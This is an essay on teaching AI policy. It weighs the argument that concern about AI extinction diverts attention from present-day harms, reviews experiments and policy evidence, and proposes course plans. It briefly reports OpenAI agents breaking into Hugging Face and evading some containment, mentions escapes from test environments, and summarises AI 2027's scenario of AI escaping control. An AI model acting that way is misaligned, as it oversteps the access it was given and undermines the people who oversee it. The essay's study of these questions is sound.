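1. Money and attention are finite, so giving more to one danger leaves less for others.
2. Extinction from AI is speculative and unlikely.
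3. AI companies gain when the public worries about it.
4. Making it a priority therefore harms people whom AI already affects.

The third step is about motives and the fourth is about effects, so either could be true without the other. Calo thought most of the signatories were genuinely concerned, but sincere people can still draw money away from work on discrimination. And a company could profit from a fear without anyone else losing attention.

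The argument also depends on the attention being taken from present-day harms rather than from something unrelated to AI. Calo accepted that in theory people can attend to both, but thought that in practice attending to one left significantly less attention for the other. He also pointed out that the word "priority" appeared in the statement.

Other critics have made narrower versions of the argument. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) accepts that a future system may have become more likely to wipe out humanity, but argues that other AI risks are as important and much more urgent. Its main example is a "rogue human" who misuses AI. An instructor persuaded by this might move class time from loss of control to weapons uplift without giving present-day harms any more. Jecker (2024) and fellow ethicists argued in a medical ethics journal that extinction makes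 headlines and diverts attention from current problems. They also blamed reporters for inviting such predictions, according to UW Medicine's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*.

The argument was still common in late 2026. KIRO 7's *UW researcher warns AI hype masks real damage* (2026) quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who wants regulators to pay attention to "the real harms", including those to education and healthcare. Mills's *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats* (2026) reports a similar complaint from the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick.

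### Is the risk still speculative?

Calo wrote in 2023 that there was "no obvious path" from chatbots to an AI that could form a hostile intent or get around every effort to contain it. In 2026, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face got around some efforts to contain them, though people stopped them within days.

In UW News' *Q&A* (September 2026), Calo said he was "a little skeptical" about the hacks that OpenAI and Anthropic had announced, because of the timing. He wondered whether OpenAI was trying to show that its systems were as scary as Anthropic's, and whether Hugging Face wanted to look relevant before Nvidia bought it. But he also called this sort of emergent behaviour "concerning". His answer doesn't show whether he still considers extinction unlikely or thinks that attention to it hurts people now.

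Calo's colleagues disagreed about what the hacks meant. Franziska Roesner, a computer scientist, was somewhat alarmed that companies were running complex systems without standard safeguards and auditing, but she did not see a runaway AI. Chirag Shah, an information scientist, partly agreed with critics who say the labs are creating a scare to distract people, but he thought the security threats were real and could be more devastating than other harms. In *Etzioni on AI*, Etzioni (2026) describes a debate with the physicist Max Tegmark over whether OpenAI's incident was rogue AI or human error. They did not agree, but both wanted AI systems to have only the access they need, and neither trusted companies to regulate themselves.

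The second premise is therefore weaker than it was in 2023, at least for small failures of control. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes, however, that there is no scientific way to determine the odds of extinction.

### Do companies gain?

Calo argued that companies might welcome talk of extinction because discussing a hypothetical threat costs them less than fixing biased or error-prone products, and because a technology that could end the world sounds powerful enough to be worth buying. He predicted that action on extinction would amount to vague white papers, workshops and donations to sympathetic laboratories.

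Responses to catastrophic risk have included binding laws as well as many workshops and white papers. One of these laws, SB 53, fits his prediction better than it might seem, because its maximum penalty per violation is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any developer large enough to need a published safety plan. But OpenAI's leaders opposed the stricter SB 1047, which they had little reason to do if every response to catastrophic risk suited them.

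Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, goes further than Calo and treats extinction as a story that the AI industry has imposed. But Brauner and Chan, two volunteers who helped collect signatures for the 2023 statement, wrote in TIME that most signatories were academics who did not work for industry. Some executives have also argued that catastrophic risk distracts from present-day harms. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, cite Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, who wanted attention on current problems instead of speculative predictions. If a company's interest is a reason to dismiss a warning about extinction, it is also a reason to dismiss Clegg's position.

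KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump's Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026) reports that founders and investors were delighted with the White House's hands-off approach to regulation. This confirms that they like light rules, which nobody disputed, but supporting Calo's third premise would require evidence that fear of extinction helped produce those rules.

### The experiments on public concern

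Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the claim about effects directly in three online experiments with 10,800 participants (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). They preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data.

The researchers assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups read five headlines with short opening texts, with one group reading about AI's existential risks, another about its immediate risks and the third about its benefits. The fourth group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated various outcomes, such as AI reproducing social biases or causing a catastrophe.

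Study 1 had 3,000 US participants in February 2024, Study 2 had 1,500 each from the US and the UK in May, and Study 3 had 4,800 from the US in June. In the table, "capability" is a rating of whether AI will cause a harm or be able to cause it, "likelihood" is the chance of the harm within ten years, and "impact" is how significant the harm would be. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values because they tested many hypotheses. An adjusted p-value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant.

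| Rating | Study | Scale | Effect of existential-risk headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability, immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood, immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
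| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact, immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If reading about extinction distracted people from immediate risks, their ratings of those risks should have fallen. Six of the seven ratings rose, although only one rise was significant. The seventh fell by 0.42 points in Study 2, which just missed significance. The drop did not recur in Study 3, an attempt to replicate the earlier results. Study 3's published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as large as Study 2's is unlikely, but a very small one is possible.

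Participants in every group of Study 3 also thought immediate risks were more likely than existential ones. This is good evidence that a few frightening headlines don't make people stop caring about bias or job losses. Hoes described the finding more cautiously than the article's title does, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

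The experiments have important limits. Participants read five short items once, so the results are weak evidence about the effects of months of heavy coverage. They answered in 2024, well before the incidents of 2026. Most importantly, participants could give every risk the highest rating, so the ratings did not require them to choose among risks. The first two studies included a ranking question, which comes closer to a choice, but the article's main test relies on the ratings.

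### Money, laws and official attention

Legislatures and funders do have to choose what to prioritize, and the evidence about them is less systematic than the evidence about individuals. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, concludes that the Zurich experiments count against a simple distraction effect on individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

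Swoboda and colleagues examine such claims by asking whether each supposed effect of extinction talk happened, whether the talk caused it, and whether it would distract from present-day harms. One claim is that the talk increases investment in AI. Funding for generative AI did rise nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. But ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry about extinction, and more investment could also pay for work on current harms. One coauthor works at the Future of Life Institute, but readers can check this reasoning without trusting the institute.

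The same questions apply to grants. In August 2023, three months after the extinction statement, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years. Its 2021 grant had been $570,000 over five years. At least one major funder was therefore still supporting work on present-day harms, although it may have decided on the grant before the statement, since approval can take months, and the grant might have been larger without the attention to extinction risk.

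Governments' record in late 2023 was mixed. President Biden's executive order covered bias, fraud and privacy as well as the most powerful models. At the Bletchley Park summit that same week, three of the four round tables on risk were about frontier dangers, and the fourth covered subjects such as democracy and human rights. Around the same time, a House of Lords committee said that exaggerated fears about human existence must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, but the committee added that nobody could rule out catastrophic risks.

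The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, which has a narrower scope, is a clearer case of displacement. The public may lose little, though, because the report left the omitted subjects to other bodies.

Interest in AI's opportunities may have drawn attention away from both present-day harms, such as discrimination, and catastrophic risks, such as extinction. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei writes that AI's opportunities, not its risks, drove many political decisions in 2025 and 2026. As Anthropic's chief executive, he is not a neutral observer, but the founders in KQED's report were delighted, which is consistent with his account.

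### What changes in a course

Calo's first premise is true of a course. In a 20-session course, a new topic must replace an existing session or share its time, and which subject would lose time is an open question.

Suppose a 20-session course has ten sessions on present-day harms, six on intellectual property and four on other subjects, and the instructor makes room for two on catastrophic risk. If both replace sessions on present-day harms, the share of sessions on those harms falls from 50% to 40%. If the instructor cuts every subject in proportion, it falls to 45%. If both replace sessions on intellectual property, it stays at 50%. A survey of public concern can't show which of these an instructor will choose.

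Students' work is also a better measure of a course than their concern about present-day harms, because courses are supposed to teach students to do things. A student may finish the course as worried about biased hiring as ever and still be unable to analyse a discrimination claim, because the instructor cut the class that taught it. Another may lose some interest in the subject and still write an excellent memo on it.

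Catastrophic risk can also displace present-day harms within a single class session. Chicago Policy Review's *AI mishaps are warning signs we can't ignore* (2026) discusses users who had xAI's chatbot digitally undress people in pictures. It asks how developers could control AI smarter than humans if Elon Musk can't reliably stop this. An instructor could use the example in the same way and make both subjects more vivid. But if the class went straight on to superintelligence, students would learn nothing about what the people in the pictures could do in court. The syllabus would still list a session on nonconsensual sexual imagery, and a coder would count it as coverage of present-day harms.

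#### How to find out

The easiest test is to compare editions of one syllabus from before and after the instructor adds sessions on catastrophic risk, and to list what was removed. The list should include readings and assignments, because an instructor can keep a class on privacy but halve its reading. It also helps to ask the instructor why each item was removed. A class may have been dropped because a law changed or a guest was unavailable, in which case the new sessions only filled the gap.

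Student work would be stronger evidence. An instructor could set the same discrimination problem in exams before and after adding the new sessions, remove names and dates from the answers, and have someone else grade them all together. Comparison with a similar course that did not change would help separate the effect of the sessions from other causes, such as better-prepared students or more use of AI to write answers.

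Small classes make this difficult. If marks typically vary by about 10 points and each class has 20 students, the margin of error on the difference between the two averages is about 6 points either way. A real fall of 4 points could easily go unnoticed. Several instructors would have to pool their results, or one instructor would have to collect them for years.

Instructors who also want to track opinions could adapt the method of *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The paper surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026, before and after the event, and examined how changes in perceived risk and priority varied with prior familiarity with the subject. A course survey should also ask about discrimination and privacy. Because a term is much longer than a talk, an incident like the attack on Hugging Face could change students' answers regardless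 of what the instructor taught.

### The mirror-image objection

Attention to present-day harms can also crowd out catastrophic risk. Instructors can always find more material on documented harms, such as a new kind of fraud or a new ruling on chatbots, and each addition is reasonable on its own. But if they keep adding material, they may never reach catastrophic harms, which are rarer but far larger.

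As with Frazier and Lessig, the case for making room for catastrophic risk rests on how large the harm could be. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to a *Nature* editorial that called for less talk of AI doomsday, takes its title from the principle that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less evidence it needs to deserve attention. In a study described by MIT Sloan (2026), 272 experts from 37 countries assessed 24 categories of AI risk and named dangerous capabilities among the five most likely sources of the most severe harms. But an instructor can't use the principle to decide how many sessions to give these risks.

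The opposite claim, that attention to present-day harms takes attention from catastrophic risk, needs the same kind of evidence as Calo's argument. The Zurich experiments could provide some, because one group read only about immediate risks. The article charts that group's ratings of existential risk, but its text gives no estimate of how much the reading changed them. Hoes and Gilardi have published their data, so another researcher could calculate this.

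*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern about AI rose when the messages stressed jobs, relationships and mental health. If anything, this suggests that present-day harms are a good way to interest people in AI risk generally, and it doesn't show that concern about catastrophe fell. Several of the researchers work for advocacy groups that want more public pressure for AI governance, so they had a practical interest in which messages worked.

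Between the 2024 and 2026 editions of George Mason's reading list, present-day harms, intellectual property and state regulation together gained four and a half of the 13 classes. The time came from both classes on international and voluntary agreements, the class on AI in legal practice, one introductory class and half a class on cybersecurity.

Catastrophic risk did not push out present-day harms in that course. The changes fit the opposite claim better, that present-day harms pushed out catastrophic risk, because frontier AI lost classes while present-day harms gained them. But they fit it only loosely. The instructors may have dropped the voluntary promises because the president changed, so they might have cut those classes even if no court had ruled on a chatbot.

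A course can give substantial time to both catastrophic risk and present-day harms, as Peter Salib's does at the University of Houston. His syllabus for a single term can't show what he left out to make room for them, but comparing it with an earlier version or asking him would.

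## Teaching both: dividing the sessions and staging the disagreement

An instructor who wants to give substantial time to both catastrophic risk and present-day harms can organise a course around the dispute over which matters more, or around legal instruments that apply to both. Teaching the dispute makes it harder for students to mistake one side's assumptions for common ground, while teaching by instrument gives them more practice writing rules.

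### Harvard's AI Triad course

Harvard Law School's spring 2026 course on frontier AI governance is subtitled "The AI Triad", after the three camps that students compare. According to the school, accelerationists generally believe that AI will dramatically improve human life, safetyists worry about catastrophic or existential risks, and skeptics doubt that AI will transform society and want attention on existing problems such as bias. Students in this course can analyse the displacement argument, which in most courses the instructor settles before the first class by choosing the topics.

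The course opens with an intensive technical introduction so students start from a similar level. They study legal texts and hold discussions with guests from each camp. They also have to think through their own interventions, such as laws, company policies, technical standards or new institutions. This last task matters most for policy teaching. There is no exam and the research paper is optional, so the course description doesn't show what the grade depends on.

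Students need the instructors' permission to enrol. The course is for people who plan to work in the technology industry, a related nonprofit or government body, or technology law, and those who have already taken a technology course get preference. A debate among such students may go much better than one in an open elective, where some students are still learning what a language model is.

Harvard Law School (2026) lists the course again for spring 2027, with three credits and almost the same description. Jonathan Zittrain will teach it with Jordi Weinstock and Joshua Joseph, and the catalogue files it under torts as well as technology law. Harvard Law School's *2026-2027 Course and Schedule Updates* (2026) lists no changes to the course as of 12 November. The catalogue dates from March 2026, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so its wording is no evidence that the instructors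 will ignore that attack.

The law school hasn't published the course's guest list. Berkman Klein's page for the course advertises a series of five talks, on subjects such as tort law for catastrophic risk and "Impact Litigation for Safe AI". None of the titles mentions bias or any of the skeptics' other main concerns. But Encode's *AI Policy at the Frontier*, a notice for one of the talks, lists two student groups as co-sponsors of the series, so the speakers may not be the guests who came to class.

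### What the camps said to each other

Zittrain also moderated a public discussion among the camps on 5 November 2025. In *AI Triad*, its notice for the event, the Berkman Klein Center promised to look for places where the camps' goals "may unexpectedly align". The Conf, a student-run site that covers academic events, published a detailed summary under the same title.

Jason Crawford, who founded the Roots of Progress Institute, spoke for the accelerationists. He compared AI to the steam engine and speculated that an "intelligence age" could sustain economic growth of 20% a year, which would double the economy in less than four years. Brian McGrail of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund agreed with much of this but thought that even a 10% chance of catastrophe justified precautions, as it would for a flight. He wanted more transparency from frontier developers, outside audits and tests before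 release, but not heavy regulation yet. According to The Conf, he named California's SB 1047 as a model for federal law. He probably meant SB 53, which California had enacted five weeks earlier.

Amba Kak, who co-directs the AI Now Institute, objected to the word "transformational" because it carries assumptions that people rarely examine. Her main concern was that a few giant companies control the direction of AI, which she considered bad for markets, democracy and national security.

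McGrail agreed with Kak that concentration of power is a major threat, and he suggested antitrust enforcement. But Kak was describing companies that are already powerful, while McGrail worried that superintelligent AI might let one company dominate everyone else. A class on this topic is therefore a good place for skeptics and safetyists to work on the same rule. The instructor could ask whether a remedy for one problem would solve the other. For example, splitting a cloud company from an AI developer might lower prices without making a superintelligent system any safer.

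### Curl's four camps

Three camps leave no obvious place for someone who expects AI to be very useful but similar to earlier technologies. In *AI Policy and the Legal System*, a set of slides from Harvard Law School, Justin Curl adds a fourth camp, the "normalists", and sorts all four by whether they think AI has a precedent and whether they expect its effects to be good or bad.

| | Good | Bad |
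|---|---|---|
| Unprecedented (a "machine god") | Accelerationists | Safetyists |
| Precedented (like the internet) | Normalists | Skeptics |

The grid helps students see that safetyists and accelerationists agree about how large the change will be. It also improves on the debate between "boomers" and "doomers" that Columbia University uses to introduce its autumn 2026 policy seminar, since neither label fits someone whose main worry is biased credit scoring. But the good-or-bad question is too crude for many of the people involved. The researchers whose work Curl summarises to explain the normalist view, for example, expect serious harms as well as benefits.

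### *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*

Two texts from April 2025 suit a class on this dispute because they disagree about how AI changes society, and students can check parts of their disagreement. Stanford's course assigned both for its first lecture.

*AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others, describes AI companies automating their own research, which speeds up progress and leads to superintelligence by the end of 2027. The story has two endings. In one, AI systems escape human control and kill almost everyone. In the other, developers slow down and keep control, but a small group of people ends up with enormous power.

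In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the view of AI as something like a separate species. They use "normal" broadly, applying it to electricity and the internet as well. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) restate their argument that a long causal chain lies between a more capable model and an effect on society, and that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. On their account, society therefore has many chances to intervene, and many limits on what AI can do lie outside the AI system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. They recommend resilience, the ability to adapt to harms nobody predicted.

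#### How the forecasts have fared

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's assessment of its own scenario, found that progress on quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, the events the scenario places between April 2025 and December 2027 would take about 49 months instead of 32, ending in May 2029. This is only a rough guide, because the scenario depends on progress speeding up once AI does the research.

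Outside forecasters had expected slower progress than the scenario's authors did. One of them, writing for FutureSearch a year later, found many of the scenario's specific predictions "scarily close" to what had happened. He also described how the authors moved their dates later during 2025, then earlier in early 2026. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved them slightly earlier again. If AGI does not arrive in 2027, that would not refute the whole scenario, since the authors had never been confident that it would, according to the Longterm Wiki's summary of a post they wrote in January 2026.

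*AI as Normal Technology* is harder to grade because it contains fewer dates. The Hugging Face attack is a good test of its claim that risks arise only when people deploy AI. OpenAI's agents harmed another company during an internal test, before any release, which seems to contradict that claim. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that giving agents a route to the internet is a kind of deployment, and that an outside limit worked because Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. Students can decide whether that reply successfully defends the claim or defines "deployment" so broadly that it covers everything.

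Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions about AI technology were "eerily accurate", but they say his predictions about its social effects were mostly wrong in direction. If that pattern holds, *AI 2027* may be a better guide to what models will be able to do than to how governments and the public will respond.

#### The November 2026 position

An instructor should add a more recent text, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* by Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026). They call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. They want researchers to ask how to speed up clinical trials, for example, because trials may become the bottleneck if AI finds new drugs quickly.

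Their chart, unlike Curl's, plots how seriously people take AI's potential against how seriously they take the bottlenecks. Many AI chief executives share a quadrant with some of the industry's strongest critics, because both groups think a capable enough AI would remove the bottlenecks. In the AI Triad, those two groups are opponents.

Kapoor and colleagues take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, but they see a widening gap between tasks with easily checked answers and open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected AI agents' research papers. They plan to repeat the tests with newer models, so a class can treat their view as a forecast with a date for checking it. They were launching a research organisation devoted to their quadrant, which gave them a reason to present it as neglected.

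### Organising sessions by instrument

The dispute over forecasts could fill a term and leave students knowing little about how to write a rule. A course organised by legal instrument avoids this by applying each instrument in turn to one catastrophic risk and one present-day harm.

Curl's slides include a method that suits this kind of course. Students name the harm, choose who should be responsible for it, list the existing legal tools, and design new law to fill the gaps. They can assign responsibility anywhere along a chain that runs from chip makers and cloud providers through AI developers to the businesses that use AI and their customers. Curl warns that rules near the start of this chain are blunter. A limit on chips affects every use of a model, while a rule on hiring software affects only employers and their suppliers.

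Curl's six examples of harm do not include loss of control, and concentration of power comes up only as a possible side effect of new rules. An instructor who used the method for catastrophic risk would need to add both.

Liability works well as the topic of a shared session. Zittrain predicted in a Harvard Magazine interview that model makers would argue that they couldn't afford to run their models if they were responsible for everything the models produced. Students can test this argument on a chatbot that defames a teacher and on one that helps someone make a weapon. Students who accept the argument in only one case have to identify the legal difference between the two.

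Transparency rules also cover both groups, but different people need the information. A rejected job applicant needs to know that software scored her and how to challenge the result. A developer's plan for preventing catastrophes is of little use to her, but it helps a regulator or an outside researcher.

#### Where the shared instrument stops working

"Audit" can mean a fairness audit of hiring software or an evaluation of whether a model helps people build weapons, but the two have little in common.

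| | Fairness audit | Weapons evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Decisions about real applicants | Harmless stand-in tasks |
| Threshold | Often a measured gap between groups | A judgement about how much extra help is too much |
| Publication | Applicants and their lawyers need the results | Some details could help an attacker |
| If the audit is wrong | A court can order compensation | There may be no adequate remedy |

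Suppose an employer's software considers 1,000 men and 1,000 women and selects 300 men and 210 women. The selection rates are 30% and 21%, a gap of 9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 13 points. The women's rate is 70% of the men's. Under a rule of thumb that US agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 80% suggests discrimination. An auditor still has to consider whether the employer can justify the gap, but has plenty of data and a number to start from.

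The invented uplift trial described earlier was far smaller, so its interval was much wider. A larger trial would narrow the interval, but it wouldn't settle how much uplift a regulator should allow. Nobody has decades of decided cases to consult, and the stand-in task may be easier or harder than making a real weapon.

Secrecy causes another problem. Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to publish a summary of a bias audit. Students who have just studied that rule may want weapons evaluations published in full too, and the instructor should explain why some details must stay private. But an employer could also cite security to hide a discriminatory result that would endanger nobody if published.

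Incident reports divide in a similar way. Wrongful face matches may be numerous and alike, so an agency can learn a lot by counting them. Escapes by AI systems from a developer's test environment are rarer, and each may need investigators with access to the company's records. If both kinds of report go into one queue, staff may overlook an escape among thousands of routine complaints. Students could draft a single reporting law with a separate route for each kind.

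### A 13-session plan

The author devised the plan below as an illustration for a general policy course that meets once a week. Nobody has tested it in a classroom. "Shared" means students work on both groups of risk in the same session.

| Session | Group | What students decide | Reason for including it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. How companies build, sell and use AI | Foundations | Who could have prevented a failure | Students can't assign duties without knowing who controls what |
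| 2. *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* | Shared | What evidence would change their minds | Extreme risk comes up early |
| 3. Discrimination | Present-day | A remedy for rejected applicants | Clear facts and established law |
| 4. Weapons uplift | Catastrophic | Whether to allow a release | Practice in acting on weak evidence |
| 5. Audits and evaluations | Shared | What each test must show, and who sees it | Compares sessions 3 and 4 |
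| 6. Consumer deception | Present-day | What a company may promise about its chatbot | Regulators already have powers to use |
| 7. Loss of control | Catastrophic | Who may order a shutdown | The Hugging Face attack supplies the facts |
| 8. Incident reporting and transparency | Shared | What companies must report, and how fast | Many small harms and rare near misses need different systems |
| 9. Privacy and surveillance | Present-day | When police may search for a face | Prepares for session 10 |
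| 10. Power concentration | Catastrophic | Which orders a government's AI agents must refuse | SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk omits it |
| 11. Job loss | Present-day | Whether to act while studies disagree | Present-day evidence can be uncertain too |
| 12. Liability and insurance | Shared | Who pays when damage exceeds a firm's assets | Shows where an ordinary remedy fails |
| 13. Staffing an AI regulator | Shared | How to divide 20 inspectors | Students have to set priorities |

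Of the 13 sessions, four cover only present-day harms, three cover only catastrophic risks, five cover both, and one is the opening session. If each shared session counts as half for each group, present-day harms get 6½ sessions (50%) and catastrophic risks get 5½ (42%). Present-day harms get more time because they include more separate problems, not because they are judged to matter more.

Students study discrimination and weapons uplift before they compare audits so that neither is just an abstract example in the shared session. Surveillance comes directly before power concentration because the same cameras can feature in both. A Kennedy School course listed by the Harvard Graduate School of Design makes a similar connection. Its description moves from algorithms that decide who gets bail, credit or a visa to the survival of democratic self-government.

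In the last session, students run a simulated state office with 20 inspectors, who could investigate discrimination complaints, check companies' privacy practices or follow up reports from frontier developers. Assigning more inspectors to one job leaves fewer for the others, so the displacement argument becomes a staffing decision with visible trade-offs. Students should also say what event would make them reassign inspectors.

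Each student writes two memos worth 25% each, one on a present-day harm (due in week 7) and one on a catastrophic risk (due in week 11). Each memo must recommend a rule or argue that existing law is enough. The final paper, worth 40%, applies one instrument to a risk from each group and explains where it stops working. Participation counts for 10%.

There is no session on copyright, which is a serious omission for some courses. Copyright belongs to neither group of risks, so an instructor who adds it has to decide which group to take the time from.

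#### For a doctrinal law course

A law course that teaches mainly from cases needs more sessions with judgments to read. A second class on discrimination replaces the forecasts in session 2, and defamation replaces job loss because courts have begun to rule on defamation. The regulator exercise becomes a second class on liability, covering causation and punitive damages. Loss of control stays and is taught through the suit against OpenAI, and power concentration can begin with *Youngstown*, the steel seizure case. With these changes, students no longer examine the forecasts that make people worry about extinction, so the instructor should assign a short reading on them for session 7.

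Some of this could fit into Harvard Law School's *Law and Artificial Intelligence*, a seminar planned for spring 2027. Its description covers how to update discrimination, consumer protection, tort and intellectual property law for AI, but doesn't mention catastrophic risk. One tort problem with damage too large for the defendant to pay would introduce that risk without changing the seminar's structure.

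Students could argue cases as well as read them. Law RPG's *Artificial Intelligence and the Law*, the syllabus for David Colarusso's 13-week course at Suffolk University in autumn 2026, gives most class time to six simulated cases and debates on AI legislation. Students take a case from trial through appeal. An instructor using the plan could run two such cases, one about a hiring tool and one about an escaped agent. The exam should have a compulsory question on each group, because students given a choice will probably pick the group with more precedents.

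#### For a security-policy course

Future security officials need more time on crises. For them, a class on emergency powers replaces the one on consumer deception, and a class on cyberattacks on infrastructure replaces the one on job loss. The cyberattack class counts as shared because its topic belongs to both groups. Together with the surveillance class, these two cover the three areas of law around which Lessig and Goldsmith built their Harvard course.

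Discrimination and privacy stay in the course because security agencies themselves use face recognition and automated screening. The class on discrimination could cover a border system that wrongly flags one group of travellers more often than others. Students who join such an agency may have to decide whether to buy that system, and a course only about enemies and accidents would prepare them poorly for that decision.

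| Sessions | General policy | Doctrinal law | Security policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundations | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Present-day harms only | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Catastrophic risks only | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Shared | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Present-day total, with half of shared | 6½ (50%) | 7 (54%) | 5 (38%) |
| Catastrophic total, with half of shared | 5½ (42%) | 5 (38%) | 7 (54%) |

Shared sessions can make these totals misleading. A class on audits could spend ten minutes on weapons and the rest on hiring and still count as half a session for each group. Instructors should split a session this way only if they assign required reading on both groups and have students make a decision about both.

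### Signs of failure, and repairs

The easiest problem to spot is a course that leaves extreme risk to the last class, especially if attendance is optional, as it was for law students at Stanford. Moving the subject to the second or third week doesn't change how many sessions each subject gets. If the last class must be optional, it could be a review or a guest talk on a subject students have already studied.

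Students can also start treating the camps as types of people, asking what "a safetyist" would say or dismissing an argument because of who usually makes it. The labels encourage this. At the November 2025 event, Zittrain had the audience hum for the camp they felt closest to, and Harvard Law Today invited readers to choose an identity with its 2026 headline about the later edition of his course, *Are you an AI idealist, alarmist, or skeptic?* A poll is a harmless way to start a discussion, but students won't learn much if they only defend their first answers.

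Jeffrey Snover, an engineer and Berkman Klein fellow, has proposed a framework that traces disagreements to differences in goals, facts and methods of analysis. He also points out that the camps use words such as "risk" and "harm" differently. An instructor can use the framework by handing out unattributed claims and asking students to find the source of each disagreement. "AI agents will soon do most AI research" is a factual claim that better evidence could settle. Whether a small chance of extinction matters more than certain harm to fewer people is mostly a question of values. Students can then argue for a claim they reject, which is harder than imitating a camp.

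An instructor who tries to be fair by inviting one guest from each camp may suggest that every question has three equally supported answers. Courts and regulators have records of discriminatory systems, while the evidence on extinction consists largely of forecasts, experiments and arguments. It would be just as misleading to give half a class to the view that AI agents never escape their developers' controls, since some have. Speakers should get equal time on questions of value, but on questions of fact students should look at the evidence first.

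The evidence also has to be current. A skeptic's essay from 2023 pairs poorly with a safety report from 2026. *Demystifying the AI Discourse* (2026), by the philosopher Lily Hu and the law professor Benjamin Sobel, is a better match because it was written after the summer's incidents and begins with them. Hu and Sobel try to identify the premises and rhetorical strategies that make debate about AI so disorienting.

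Graded work that covers only one group is harder to notice, because the session list may still look balanced. If students can choose any topic for a single large paper, some will spend most of their effort on the group they already cared about. Replacing the long paper with two short memos, one on each group, solves the problem without adding pages. An instructor who wants to keep the long paper can require a section in which students apply their proposed rule to a risk from the other group and report whether it still works.
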